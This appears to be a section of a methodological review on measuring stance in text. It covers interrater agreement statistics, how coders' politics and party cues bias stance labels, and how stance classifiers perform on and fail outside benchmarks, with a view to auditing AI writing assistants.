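The best evidence for the other side is in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, a task with known right answers, and assembled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs. They estimated lucky agreement from how often two people made the same mistake, and subtracted it to get the true reliability. Percent agreement accounted for 84% of the variation in true reliability and AC1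 for 72%, but kappa and alpha for only 31%. When the split between the right answers changed from even to 99 to 1, average kappa fell from about 0.37 to 0.04, although true reliability barely changed.

That result is serious evidence against kappa, but it may not apply to stance. A bar is just as easy to measure when most of the answers are the same, but a person who has read fifty neutral sentences in a row may start marking everything "no stance". Two such people would agree most of the time while missing the sentences that matter for an audit. Zhao and colleagues also found that an older index equivalent to PABAK rose from 0.40 to 0.64 as the number of answer options went from two to eight, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58.

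No single number fully measures how much coders agree, so kappa or alpha is more useful when published with the table of counts. In the example with 90% "no stance", the counts show that each coder marked ten sentences as taking a stance, but only five were the same. Readers can understand these counts without taking a side on what chance agreement means.

### Sentences and spoken statements

Agreement can be fairly high for single sentences. Mohanty and colleagues had two people read 150 news sentences with some surrounding text and decide whether each one favoured someone or something, opposed them or took no stance. They agreed on 86%, with a kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.76 in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. (A lower figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.643, counts a language model as a third coder, so it doesn't measure agreement between people.) For sentences about global warming, though,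 alpha has been as low as 0.54 to 0.64.

Agreement was much lower for spoken remarks. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied online discussions of proposals such as electing the US president by popular vote. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing the proposal, supporting it or neither, and all four agreed on only 15. Fleiss' kappa was 0.397. Ordinal alpha was higher, at 0.558, because most disagreements were between "neither" and one of the sides, not between opposite sides.

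These figures are imprecise because they come from only 40 statements. The 95% interval for ordinal alpha runs from 0.370 to 0.706, which is consistent with either poor or acceptable coding. The contrast with the news sentences is still probably real, because the interval for Fleiss' kappa ends at 0.541, below the interval of 0.68 to 0.86 that a rough calculation gives for the news sentences.

Text length is only one possible reason for the contrast. People thinking aloud may also be vaguer than journalists, and the students had to use one label for neutral, unclear or mixed statements. Coding a whole paragraph could raise or lower agreement, since it gives coders more evidence but also more chances to weigh conflicting sentences differently.

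### When coders have to infer the stance

The study that compared tweets with survey answers shows how much agreement can vary within a single task. Joseph and colleagues labelled 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Five of the researchers did the coding, partly to protect the survey respondents' privacy. Two of them labelled each tweet as pro, anti or neutral, and a third settled any disagreement. The coders also recorded whether they were very, somewhat or not at all confident, and used "very" only for tweets that stated a stance explicitly.

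When both coders were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet, whatever the target. When only one was very confident, alpha was between 0.7 and 0.9. At least one coder was very confident about 72% of the tweets on masks, 60% of those on vaccines and 52% of those on Trump, but only 39% of those on lockdowns. For the other 61% of lockdown tweets, alpha fell to 0.40.

Some of these tweets were barely about lockdowns. Others were relevant but did not show what the writer thought of the policy. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom also supported lockdowns on health grounds. In one widely shared tweet, the writer said that staying at home with children was more stressful than going to work. A reader can tell that the writer is tired of lockdowns, but not whether the writer wants them to end.

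Part of the drop in alpha could be a prevalence effect, because the coders mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no clue, and those must have been more common among the uncertain cases. But the homeschooling tweets show that stance was also really difficult to judge. "Lockdowns" covered closed schools, closed restaurants and cancelled events, and a person can support some of these measures and resent others. An audit could avoid some of this difficulty by asking about one specific measure. Recording confidence also helps, because an average over all the tweets would have hidden that coders agreed well on explicit stances and poorly on inferred ones.

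### The effect of context

Coders' labels also depend on what they see besides the text. In an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017), in *ConStance*, had online workers label 562 tweets from the 2016 US election as supporting Trump, supporting Hillary Clinton or neither. At least three workers labelled each tweet under each of six conditions. They saw the tweet alone, or with one of the following:

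- the writer's name and profile picture
- the writer's full profile
- the writer's two previous tweets
- the writer's two previous political tweets
- the party with which the writer had registered to vote

The researchers measured agreement as the average share of workers who chose the most popular label for a tweet. Agreement was 0.84 when workers saw only the tweet. With added context, it ranged from 0.82 for the full profile to 0.88 for either political tweets or party. These figures are less impressive than they look, because they aren't corrected for chance and a two-to-one split among three workers already scores 0.67. If every disagreement was a two-to-one split, a score of 0.84 would mean that workers were unanimous on only about half the tweets.

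Across all six conditions combined, agreement fell to 0.77, and the six majority labels were identical for only 43% of the tweets. Small panels would produce similar numbers even if context had no effect on the labels, so these figures don't prove that it did. If there were two labels and every worker had a 77% chance of choosing a tweet's more popular label, whatever the context, panels of three would have an average agreement of 0.82, and six such panels would all reach the same majority label on 42% of the tweets.

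The kinds of mistakes the workers made are better evidence. The researchers fitted a statistical model, also called ConStance, that estimates the writer's true stance along with the errors caused by each context and each worker. Without context, workers often chose "neutral" for people the model classified as Trump or Clinton supporters. When they knew the writer's party, they made the opposite mistake and chose a side for people the model classified as neutral. The researchers also read 90 of the disputed tweets and concluded that workers who knew the party often made mistakes because they paid too little attention to the text.

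Knowing the writer's party therefore increased agreement partly by giving coders the same prejudice. Joseph and colleagues wanted to know which candidate the writer supported, so some background was legitimate evidence for them. Such background is less useful in an audit of expressed stance. Coders should see the whole post, so that they can interpret "that is why I deleted my account", but they should not be told the writer's politics or whether an assistant was involved.

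### Averaging several coders

When a study uses the average of several ratings, the agreement between individual coders understates the reliability of its scores. The Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rating, measured by the ICC, and *k* is the number of coders per text. If *r* is 0.30, which is poor, adding coders raises the reliability of their average rating as follows.

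| Coders per text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The improvement comes from coders' individual quirks cancelling out, and it slows as more coders are added. Going from one coder to ten adds 0.51, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.09.

Wong and Paritosh (2022) measured this kind of gain in *k-Rater Reliability*. They had 13 people rate 353 pairs of words for similarity in meaning, then collected a second set of ratings the same way. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, and averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. Word similarity is probably easier to judge than stance, but the same formula applies to both.

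Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures, because the single-coder figure describes the coding process and the averaged figure describes the scores that the study uses. The averaged figure would suit Röttger and colleagues' paragraphs, which had about ten readers each, but not Jakesch and colleagues' sentences, most of which had a single label. The formula doesn't apply to majority votes, and no equivalent exists for them, so a researcher who uses them has to repeat the coding with new people or simulate a repetition by resampling the existing labels.

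Averaging cannot remove an error that coders share, such as a tendency to give polished prose extra points. This shared error raises agreement statistics just as real differences in stance do. Suppose that out of every 100 units of variance in single ratings, 20 come from real differences in stance, 10 from a shared reaction to polish (unrelated to stance) and 70 from the quirks of individual coders. The reliability of a single rating is (20 + 10)/100, or 0.30. Averaging the ratings of ten coders reduces the 70 to 7 and raises reliability to 30/37, or 0.81. But real differences in stance account for only 20/37, or 54%, of the variance in those averages, and adding more coders cannot raise that share above two thirds.

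### The customary thresholds

Researchers often treat 0.80 as good agreement and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. These thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha. In his textbook on content analysis, he advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed another popular scale, for kappa, which labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

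The same result can look quite different on the two scales. The ordinal alpha of 0.558 for the deliberation statements is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. Changing the statistic can also change the label. The personality disorder ratings went from "moderate" to "substantial" when AC1 replaced kappa, which is why Vach and Gerke object to using Landis and Koch's words for AC1.

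A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how the scores will be used. Random disagreement matters much less when comparing large groups than when judging one essay. If coders favour assisted prose by a few points, a study looking for a shift of that size can't reliably distinguish the bias from a real shift, even with an alpha above 0.80.

High agreement doesn't establish validity. In the *ConStance* experiment, workers agreed equally well, at 0.84, whether they saw a tweet alone or with two previous tweets. The researchers trained a classifier on each set of labels and tested it on 318 other people, whose stance they had worked out from everything available about them. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the classifier scored 0.61 when trained on labels from tweets alone and 0.71 when trained on labels from tweets with previous tweets. When workers saw party information, their agreement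 was higher, at 0.88, but the classifier trained on their labels scored only 0.68.

In the survey comparison, Joseph and colleagues excluded tweets on which either coder had no confidence. The coders recognised almost none of the people who had given a neutral survey answer. Among people with a definite survey answer, about a quarter of those the coders labelled anti-Trump had said they supported Trump. The mismatches consistently leaned liberal. The coders could still have read many of these tweets correctly, since a tweet need not match its writer's opinion, but agreement between the coders couldn't show whether it did.

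### Separate figures for assisted and unassisted text

A single agreement figure for a whole audit can be misleading, because it may hide a difference between assisted and unassisted text. If coders agree on 95% of the unassisted posts and 75% of the assisted ones, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall figure is 85%.

With kappa, the combined figure can even be far higher than the figure for either group. Suppose two coders decide whether posts favour a policy. Each finds 10 favourable posts among 100 unassisted ones and 90 among 100 assisted ones, and they agree on 90 posts in each group. Kappa is 0.44 in both groups, for the same reason as in the example with 90% "no stance". In the combined set, each coder has labelled exactly half the posts favourable, so expected agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Kappa is higher because it now also reflects how well the coders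 tell the two groups apart. They might do that by reading the arguments, or by recognising the assistant's style and assuming that such posts favour the policy.

Kappas calculated separately for assisted and unassisted posts can also differ just because the mix of labels differs. If coders agree on 90% of the posts in each group, but unassisted posts split evenly and 90% of assisted posts favour the policy, kappa will be 0.80 for the unassisted posts and 0.44 for the assisted ones. That gap wouldn't mean that assisted prose is harder to code. An audit should therefore publish the percent agreement and the table of counts for each group next to its kappa or alpha.

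## Do coders' own political views change the stance they see?

Coders may disagree about a text because their politics differ. If most of them have similar politics, their views can bias their labels in the same direction. Averaging the labels doesn't remove this shared bias, and agreement statistics don't reveal it.

### How politics could change a label

Psychologists have described several ways that people's views can affect how they read a text. Contrast makes a text that opposes the coder's view seem more extreme than it is, while assimilation makes a text that differs only slightly from that view seem closer to it. The hostile media effect is the tendency of partisans on both sides to see balanced coverage as slanted against them. In a 1985 experiment, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports on the 1982 massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports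 favoured the other side.

Coders who know or guess which party a statement came from may also code it as taking that party's usual position. This mistake requires only some knowledge of the parties, so coders with opposite politics can both make it.

Suppose a coder strongly supports a carbon tax. Each mechanism predicts a different error.

| Mechanism | Text | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Mildly against the tax | Strongly against |
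| Assimilation | Mildly in favour of the tax | Strongly in favour |
| Hostile media effect | Balanced | Against |
| Reliance on party labels | Vague, from a party known to oppose the tax | Against, whatever the coder's own view |

Here, contrast lowers one text's score and assimilation raises another's. A study that estimates only each coder's average tilt could therefore find little tilt, even if both effects occur.

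### A small tilt on global warming

Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, measured how coders' political party affects their stance labels. They took 2,050 opinions from US news articles. Each opinion was a clause that a journalist attributed to someone, such as everything after "that" in "Scientists believe that climate change requires immediate action". Coders saw only this clause, tidied into a sentence, and judged whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the proposition that global warming is a serious concern. Eight people labelled each sentence, giving 16,400 labels. The 398 coders came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and labelled 30 to 50 sentences each.

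Alpha was only 0.54 to 0.64 over the five rounds of coding. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, but a few sentences received all three. "The global warming debate is over" could come from a scientist who considers the evidence settled or a sceptic who thinks the scare has passed.

Simply comparing Republicans' labels with everyone else's could mislead, because the Republicans might have received more alarming sentences. Luo and colleagues instead fitted a hierarchical model, which gives each sentence a number *q* for its stance and each coder a number *w* for their tilt. It converts the sum of the two into probabilities:

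P("agree") = g(q + w − c₂)

P("disagree") = 1 − g(q + w − c₁)

Here *g* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *c₁* and *c₂* are thresholds that the model estimates. "Neutral" gets the remaining probability.

The model can separate *q* from *w* because several coders label each sentence and each coder labels many sentences. If all eight coders choose "agree", the sentence gets a high *q*. If one coder keeps choosing "agree" where the other seven choose "neutral", that coder gets a high *w*. The model also assumes that coders' tilts cluster around an average that depends on characteristics such as party, gender and age. The party effect is the difference in this average between parties.

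Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other coders to choose "agree", with a standard deviation of 0.016, and correspondingly less likely to choose "disagree". Democrats leaned slightly the other way. Luo and colleagues had predicted the direction of the Republican lean, reasoning that sceptics would tend to hear exaggeration in a sentence about global warming, which is a form of contrast.

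The effect of party is small. The final labels were 38% "agree" and 20% "disagree". If other coders used the labels in those proportions, Republicans would choose "agree" for about 40% of sentences and "disagree" for about 19%. Their average score would be about 1.4 points higher on a scale where "disagree" is 0, "neutral" is 50 and "agree" is 100. Gender mattered almost as much as party, with women 1.04 times as likely to choose "agree". *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) cites Luo and colleagues for the claim that party "can significantly shape" stance labels, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 1.05.

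The design may have kept the effect small, however. The coders saw bare clauses, with no speaker or newspaper to react to. Party is also an imperfect guide to opinion, since some Republicans worry about the climate. The model gives each coder the same bias for every sentence, so it would miss a coder who overstates the stance of some sentences and understates that of others. The direction of the effect is uncertain too, because the proposition was always that global warming *is* serious. Republicans who chose "agree" more readily would have produced the same result as Republicans who read the sentences as more alarmed.

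### Party names have a larger effect

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, found a much larger effect when they varied the party name on a statement. They gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attached a randomly chosen party name, or none, to each. One coder might read that "we Greens" stand for a modern and objective immigration policy, while another read that "we Social Democrats" do. The coders labelled each statement as positive or negative about immigration, or as neutral or unclear.

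Coders were more likely to call a statement positive if it carried the Greens' name, and less likely if it carried the name of the FPÖ, a populist radical-right party. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), which repeated the experiment with language models, reprints the human coefficients from a logistic regression. They are 0.96 for the Greens and −0.75 for the FPÖ, relative to statements with no party name. A statement with a 50% chance of a positive label without a party name would therefore have a 72% chance with the Greens' name and a 32% chance with the FPÖ's. The coefficients for the two mainstream parties were within 0.01 of zero.

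The effect is smaller for clear statements. If a statement had a 95% chance of a positive label without a party name, the chance would be 98% if it named the Greens and 90% if it named the FPÖ. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely more on party names when a statement is ambiguous. But in the regressions in their online appendix, they found no statistically significant interaction between party name and ambiguity. Party names may influence coders just as strongly when a statement is clear, but seldom change the label.

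This experiment tested the effect of coders' beliefs about the parties, not of their own politics. It still matters for an audit, because hiding the writer's party doesn't help if the text itself names a party. Suppose an assistant adds "as the Greens have long argued" to a vague paragraph about immigration. Coders might reasonably take this as a sign of the writer's stance, but they might also read the rest of the paragraph as more favourable to immigration than it is.

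Political labels don't always have such an effect. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave 985 people a biased liberal or conservative news article. Showing people a political classification of the article did not change how biased they found it. Warning them about media bias beforehand made them see more bias, so a researcher who tells coders to watch for an assistant's bias may change the scores.

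Coders can also infer a position without seeing a party name. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) ran preregistered experiments in the Netherlands and the United States for *Whose truth is it anyway?*. Some of the sentences they used had no explicit position, and people who knew more about politics were more likely to read a stance into these. The patterns of disagreement differed between the two countries, so results from Dutch coders may not apply to American ones.

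### What Democrats and Republicans see

Some of the most detailed comparisons of partisans use pictures. Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2025), in *Media choice and audience perceptions*, showed 2,089 Americans eight images each from news coverage of migrant caravans, without captions or sources. On a seven-point scale, Republicans rated images of Republican politicians 1.18 points more positive in tone than images of women and children. Democrats rated images of Republican politicians the most negative. Both comparisons are within a party, so they don't measure the gap between the parties on any single image.

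The two parties agreed much more closely when they guessed whether an image came from a liberal or a conservative outlet. Compared with images of trespassing and other violations, images of women and children made Democrats 15 percentage points more likely to guess a liberal outlet, and Republicans 12 points. For close-ups of men, the figures were 12 and 13 points. Guessing an image's side is more like stance coding than judging its tone is, so coders' politics may bias their answers less when they are asked which side a text takes. However, the guesses weren't always right, as liberal outlets did not use close-ups of men more often.

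Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, analyzed about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults and found that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings depends on the image. Sirotkina randomly split each party's raters into halves and calculated the party gap for each image separately in each half. Across images, the two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.20 for gaps between men and women. If Republicans rated every image a point higher, the gaps would differ between images only by chance and the correlation would be near zero. But people were rating their attitudes to the images, so part of the gap may reflect what they like and not how they interpret the images.

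In a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans compared anonymized answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to favour Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw almost all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

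The hostile media effect alone can't explain this, because it would have made Democrats see a slant toward Republicans. Both parties may have noticed something real in the answers, or both may have expected AI to lean left.

People's party affiliation affected how much change in slant they saw. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the perceived leftward slant fell, particularly among Republicans. An audit of that instruction would therefore show a larger effect if Republicans scored the same texts.

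### Error or information?

When coders with different political views see different stances in the same text, some researchers treat the differences as errors to remove, while others treat them as information to report for each group.

The Austrian experiment is a good case for removing party names, since the policy in each statement stayed the same when the name changed. Luo and colleagues also used a second model to estimate how likely a typical coder was to choose each label for a sentence, after adjusting for each coder's biases and attention.

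Perspectivism is the view that researchers should preserve disagreement among coders. Sirotkina distinguishes a weak form, which may give some coders more weight but still produces one label, from a strong form, which keeps every label and records who gave it. In Sirotkina's view, a single label favours the largest group of coders. Luo and colleagues' coders, for example, were 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans.

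Sirotkina accepts that a single answer suits factual questions, such as whether a bill passed, but argues for the strong form when people evaluate something, such as tone or toxicity. Stance falls in between. "The city should close the shelter" opposes the shelter regardless of who reads it, and a coder who labels it favourable has made a mistake. It is less clear how to label sentences that only imply a position. Van der Velden and colleagues point out that a strict linguistic rule would label them "not a stance", which makes the well-informed coders wrong. But those coders may be a better guide to how a newspaper's readers would understand the sentence.

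The right choice therefore depends on what the audit is meant to measure. A difference between Democratic and Republican readers is part of the result if the audit measures how the public perceives assisted writers. If it measures the stance expressed in the text, the difference is a sign that at least one group may be misreading the text.

Keeping coders' disagreement in the training data can also improve classifiers. Luo and colleagues' classifier was about two percentage points more accurate in validation when they trained it on the estimated probabilities of all three labels instead of only the most likely one. Xu and colleagues asked 36 people to compare two models' labels for hate speech and abusive conversations, and the participants generally preferred those from the model trained on the full spread of coders' labels. Neither result shows that the disagreement was political, because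 coders also disagree when a text is ambiguous or when they are careless.

Strong perspectivism needs many coders. Luo and colleagues' data had eight coders per sentence and 21% Republicans, so the average sentence had 1.7 Republican labels. If the coders were assigned at random, about 15% of sentences would have had none. Sirotkina had roughly thirty raters from each party per image. Most stance studies can't estimate a party gap for each text, but they can compare averages over many texts, which is enough to estimate influence.

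*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports that coders' political identity and gender were associated with how they labelled both American images and Dutch texts. It considers adjusting labels for the coder's identity, weighting them to match a population, and modelling the groups separately. Weighting helps estimate how the public would read a text, but it doesn't necessarily bring the score closer to the stance the text expresses, since most of the public might misread the text.

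### When the bias cancels out

A coder's tilt on a text is how far their score differs from the text's actual stance. When the same coder scores both versions of a text,

measured influence = true influence + (tilt on assisted version − tilt on unassisted version)

Suppose an assistant moves a text's true stance from 60 to 70, so its true influence is +10. If a coder's political views shift every score by the same amount, the measured influence is still +10, because the shift cancels when the first score is subtracted from the second. A shift that depends on the text's side, strength or style may not fully cancel.

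| How the coder scores | Unassisted | Assisted | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Constant tilt: adds 5 to every text | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| Contrast: opposes the policy and adds 5 to texts above 65 | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Assimilation: is at 60 and sees a text at 70 as closer to that view | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Reaction to style: adds 5 to polished prose | 60 | 75 | +15 |

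Now suppose the assistant only polishes the text, and its stance stays at 60. The coders with a constant tilt, contrast or assimilation would all correctly measure no influence, because both versions have the same stance. The coder who reacts to style would measure an influence of +5. A reaction to style can therefore make a coder record a change in stance that didn't happen, while contrast and assimilation can exaggerate or hide a real one.

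If Republicans scored all the assisted texts and other coders scored all the unassisted ones, even a constant tilt like the one Luo and colleagues found would add about 1.4 points to the estimate. Assigning texts to coders at random prevents this on average. Adjusting for each coder, as Röttger and colleagues did, also removes a constant tilt, but it doesn't remove a tilt that appears only when the coder reads assisted texts.

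Contrast can also make an extremity shift look like a directional one. The two writers' texts moved from 40 to 25 and from 60 to 75, an average change of zero. A coder who supports the policy might score the text at 25 as a 15 and the others correctly. The measured changes would then be −25 and +15, and the assistant would seem to push texts against the policy by 5 points on average.

Adding a coder from the other side helps measure the average direction of change but not the change in extremity. If an opponent of the policy sees the text at 75 as an 85, the two coders' average scores for the assisted texts are 20 and 80. The average directional change is correctly zero again, but each text appears to have moved 20 points further from neutral when it really moved 15. A politically balanced panel can therefore still exaggerate how extreme an assistant makes people's writing.

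A simple check is to estimate the influence separately for Democratic and Republican coders and compare the results. This comparison needs a lot of data because, if each party supplies half of the ratings and the errors in the ratings are independent, the difference between the parties' estimates has twice the standard error of the overall estimate. An audit just large enough to detect an influence of 5 points could detect a party difference only if it were about 10 points or more. If a large enough audit finds similar estimates in both groups, party differences are probably not driving the result, although both groups could still be reacting to the polish of the writing.

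## How well do stance classifiers work, and where do they fail?

Coding thousands of posts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a stance classifier on a smaller set that people have labelled. They then test it on a benchmark, a public collection of labelled texts used to compare classifiers. A good benchmark score shows that the classifier can usually tell which side a short human post is on, but an audit of an assistant needs something rather different.

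### From text to label

In the most common definition of stance detection, a classifier receives a text and a target and chooses "favour", "against" or "neither", although the number of labels varies from two to four, according to *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021).

Mohammad and colleagues built a simple classifier for their tweets that uses only surface wording. It records which short sequences of words and letters a tweet contains and learns a weight for each. They trained a separate classifier for each target, because the words that signal support for atheism are little help in detecting stance toward Hillary Clinton.

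A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model, such as BERT, that has already learned from a large amount of text. The model reads the text and the target together, and an extra final layer produces one number for each label. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(label) = exp(number for that label) ÷ sum of exp(number) over all the labels

If the numbers are 2.0 for "favour", 0.5 for "against" and 0.1 for "neither", the probabilities are 73%, 16% and 11%. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to raise the probability of the label the coders chose. *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection* (Reuver, 2024) found that giving the model the text and target together usually works better than having it process them separately, though not on every dataset.

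An embedding-based classifier uses a language model without retraining it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have similar lists. Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged the embeddings of human-written texts in favour of a topic, did the same for those against it, and scored each new text by its similarity to the two averages. For each topic, they combined the results from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

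The resulting score is a confidence that the text is in favour, which differs from how strongly the text is in favour. One simple way to calculate such a score would be

score = 100 × g(10 × (similarity to the favourable average − similarity to the opposing average))

where *g* is again the logistic function. A post with similarities of 0.62 and 0.50 would score 77. If an assistant rewrote it and the similarities became 0.66 and 0.48, it would score 86. The extra nine points might mean that the post now makes a stronger case, or that it makes the same case in more typical words.

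### Reading an F1 score

Accuracy, the share of texts that get the right label, can make a classifier look good just because one label is very common. Most stance researchers therefore use F1, which they calculate separately for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a given stance label, precision is the share of texts the classifier assigns that label that are labeled correctly, and recall is the share of texts with that stance that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Here is how a hypothetical classifier performs on 100 texts.

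| Correct label | Classifier chose "favour" | Classifier chose "against" | Classifier chose "neither" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 24 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Against | 6 | 42 | 2 | 50 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

The classifier's accuracy is 72% and its macro-F1 is 0.64. Its F1 is 0.84 for "against", 0.69 for "favour" (precision 24/40, recall 24/30) and 0.40 for "neither".

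Some benchmarks average only the F1 scores for "favour" and "against", which here gives 0.76. Neutral texts still affect this average, because the ten that the classifier called favourable reduce the precision of "favour". But the score looks respectable even though the classifier mislabelled 14 of the 20 neutral texts.

### Four benchmarks

*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the competition that produced the best-known benchmark. The benchmark consists of the tweets on atheism, abortion and other targets discussed earlier, plus some about Donald Trump. The organisers found the tweets by their hashtags and removed those hashtags, since one like "#HillNo" would reveal the stance. Competitors could train on about 70% of the tweets for five of the targets, but got no labelled tweets about Trump.

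The UKP corpus labels arguments rather than stance alone. In *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018) took sentences from web pages on eight topics and had people label each as a supporting argument, an opposing argument or no argument. An argument had to include evidence or reasoning, so "We should abolish all Federal wage standards" counts as no argument about the minimum wage, although its stance is obvious. If an assistant added a reason to that sentence, the correct label would change to "opposing argument" even though the position stayed the same.

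*P-Stance* (Li, Sosea and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, collected during the 2020 US election. These tweets average 30 words, compared with 17 in the 2016 benchmark, and more of them refer to the target indirectly.

VAST, short for "varied stance topics", tests classifiers on new targets. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, Allaway and McKeown (2020) built the dataset from *New York Times* readers' comments, covering thousands of topics, most with only one or two examples. None of the 600 topics in the main test set appears in the training data, and only 16% are worded much like a training topic.

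| Benchmark | Size | Who labelled each text | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 Task 6 | 4,870 tweets, 6 targets | At least 8 online workers | 82% chose the most popular label |
| UKP corpus | 25,492 sentences, 8 topics | 7 online workers | Kappa of 0.72 between two experts on a sample |
| P-Stance | 21,574 tweets, 3 targets | 3 online workers | Alpha of 0.81 |
| VAST | 23,525 comment–topic pairs, 5,634 topics | 3 online workers | Alpha of 0.43, with 75% agreement |

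Agreement figures for some benchmarks are higher partly because the researchers removed difficult texts. Mohammad and colleagues set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of the workers agreed, which raised agreement from 73% to 82%. Li and colleagues' alpha was only 0.60 until they dropped the label "none". Their final collection is also 28% smaller than the 30,000 tweets they started with. An auditor can't discard difficult posts, because an assistant may have made their positions hard to read.

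### The older scores

In the 2016 competition, the best of 19 teams scored 67.8 out of 100 on the five targets with training data. Always guessing each target's most common stance scored 65.2, and the organisers' own word-sequence classifier scored 69.0. On tweets about Trump, the best team scored 56.3.

By 2021, a version of BERT trained on tweets scored 80.5 on P-Stance, well above the score of about 35 from always guessing the most common stance. The 13-point rise over five years is not a reliable measure of how much classifiers improved, because P-Stance has no "neither" label, which makes the task easier.

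All these scores are out of date, because they come from models far weaker than current ones. The failures researchers found in those models are still useful, since they show what a benchmark score can miss.

### Classifiers that don't need the target

A stance classifier can score about as well without seeing the target, even though stance depends on the target. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) trained BERT classifiers with and without the target. On the 2016 tweets, macro-F1 was 0.695 with the target and 0.675 without it. On a much larger collection of tweets about company mergers, it was 0.720 either way, close to the human experts' 0.736.

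This was possible because hardly any tweets in these collections appeared with more than one target, which let the classifiers rely on words that usually went with one label. For example, "block" appeared in 22% of the merger tweets that suggested a merger would fail.

Kaushal and colleagues then rebuilt the merger collection to stop such shortcuts from working. They added opposite versions of the targets, which turned support into opposition, and paired tweets with mergers the tweets didn't discuss. The score without the target fell to 0.26, and even with the target the classifier scored only 0.51.

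A classifier that does well without seeing the target hasn't necessarily learned a spurious shortcut. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023), a study of replies to rumours, attributes much of this success to replies whose stance is clear without the rumour. For instance, a reply that calls something a lie denies the rumour, whatever the rumour is.

This failure can matter even though an audit usually has one fixed target per topic. A classifier that relies on a few typical words may give a different result when an assistant merely changes those words. If the assistant replaces "stop" with "block" in a tweet about a merger, the measured stance could shift even though the meaning stays the same.

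### Moving to new texts

Benchmark scores normally come from test texts that resemble the training texts. *Is my stance the same as your stance?* (Ng and Carley, 2022) trained classifiers on one of seven Twitter datasets and tested them on another. The average F1 was 0.33, about what random guessing achieves with three equally common labels.

Training on the combined datasets raised the average to 0.69. However, testing a model on texts from the same seven datasets it was trained on gives it an advantage, so it might still perform poorly on an eighth. Ng and Carley also found that the labels were inconsistent, both within and between datasets. Some of the loss in performance may therefore come from coders who followed different rules, not from the classifiers.

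Adding more topics to the training data does not reliably help. Reuver found no relationship between the number of training topics and performance. An auditor who applies a classifier from a public benchmark to essays should therefore expect it to do worse than its published score, possibly much worse, and should check it on labelled essays first.

### Small edits, large changes

In *Stance Detection Benchmark*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested how classifiers react to edits that shouldn't affect stance. They trained classifiers on ten datasets separately and another model on all ten together. They then altered the test texts in three ways and measured the percentage drop in average macro-F1.

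| Edit | Trained on each dataset separately | Trained on all ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Two spelling mistakes in each input | −9.9% | −13.9% |
| "False is not true" added to each sentence | −4.3% | −12.3% |
| Translation into German and back | −2.8% | −4.7% |

The model trained on all ten datasets was more accurate on the original texts but less robust to changes in them. In one case, it correctly classified "So much easier for parents!" as supporting a longer school day, but its label flipped after the researchers misspelled words in both the comment and the target.

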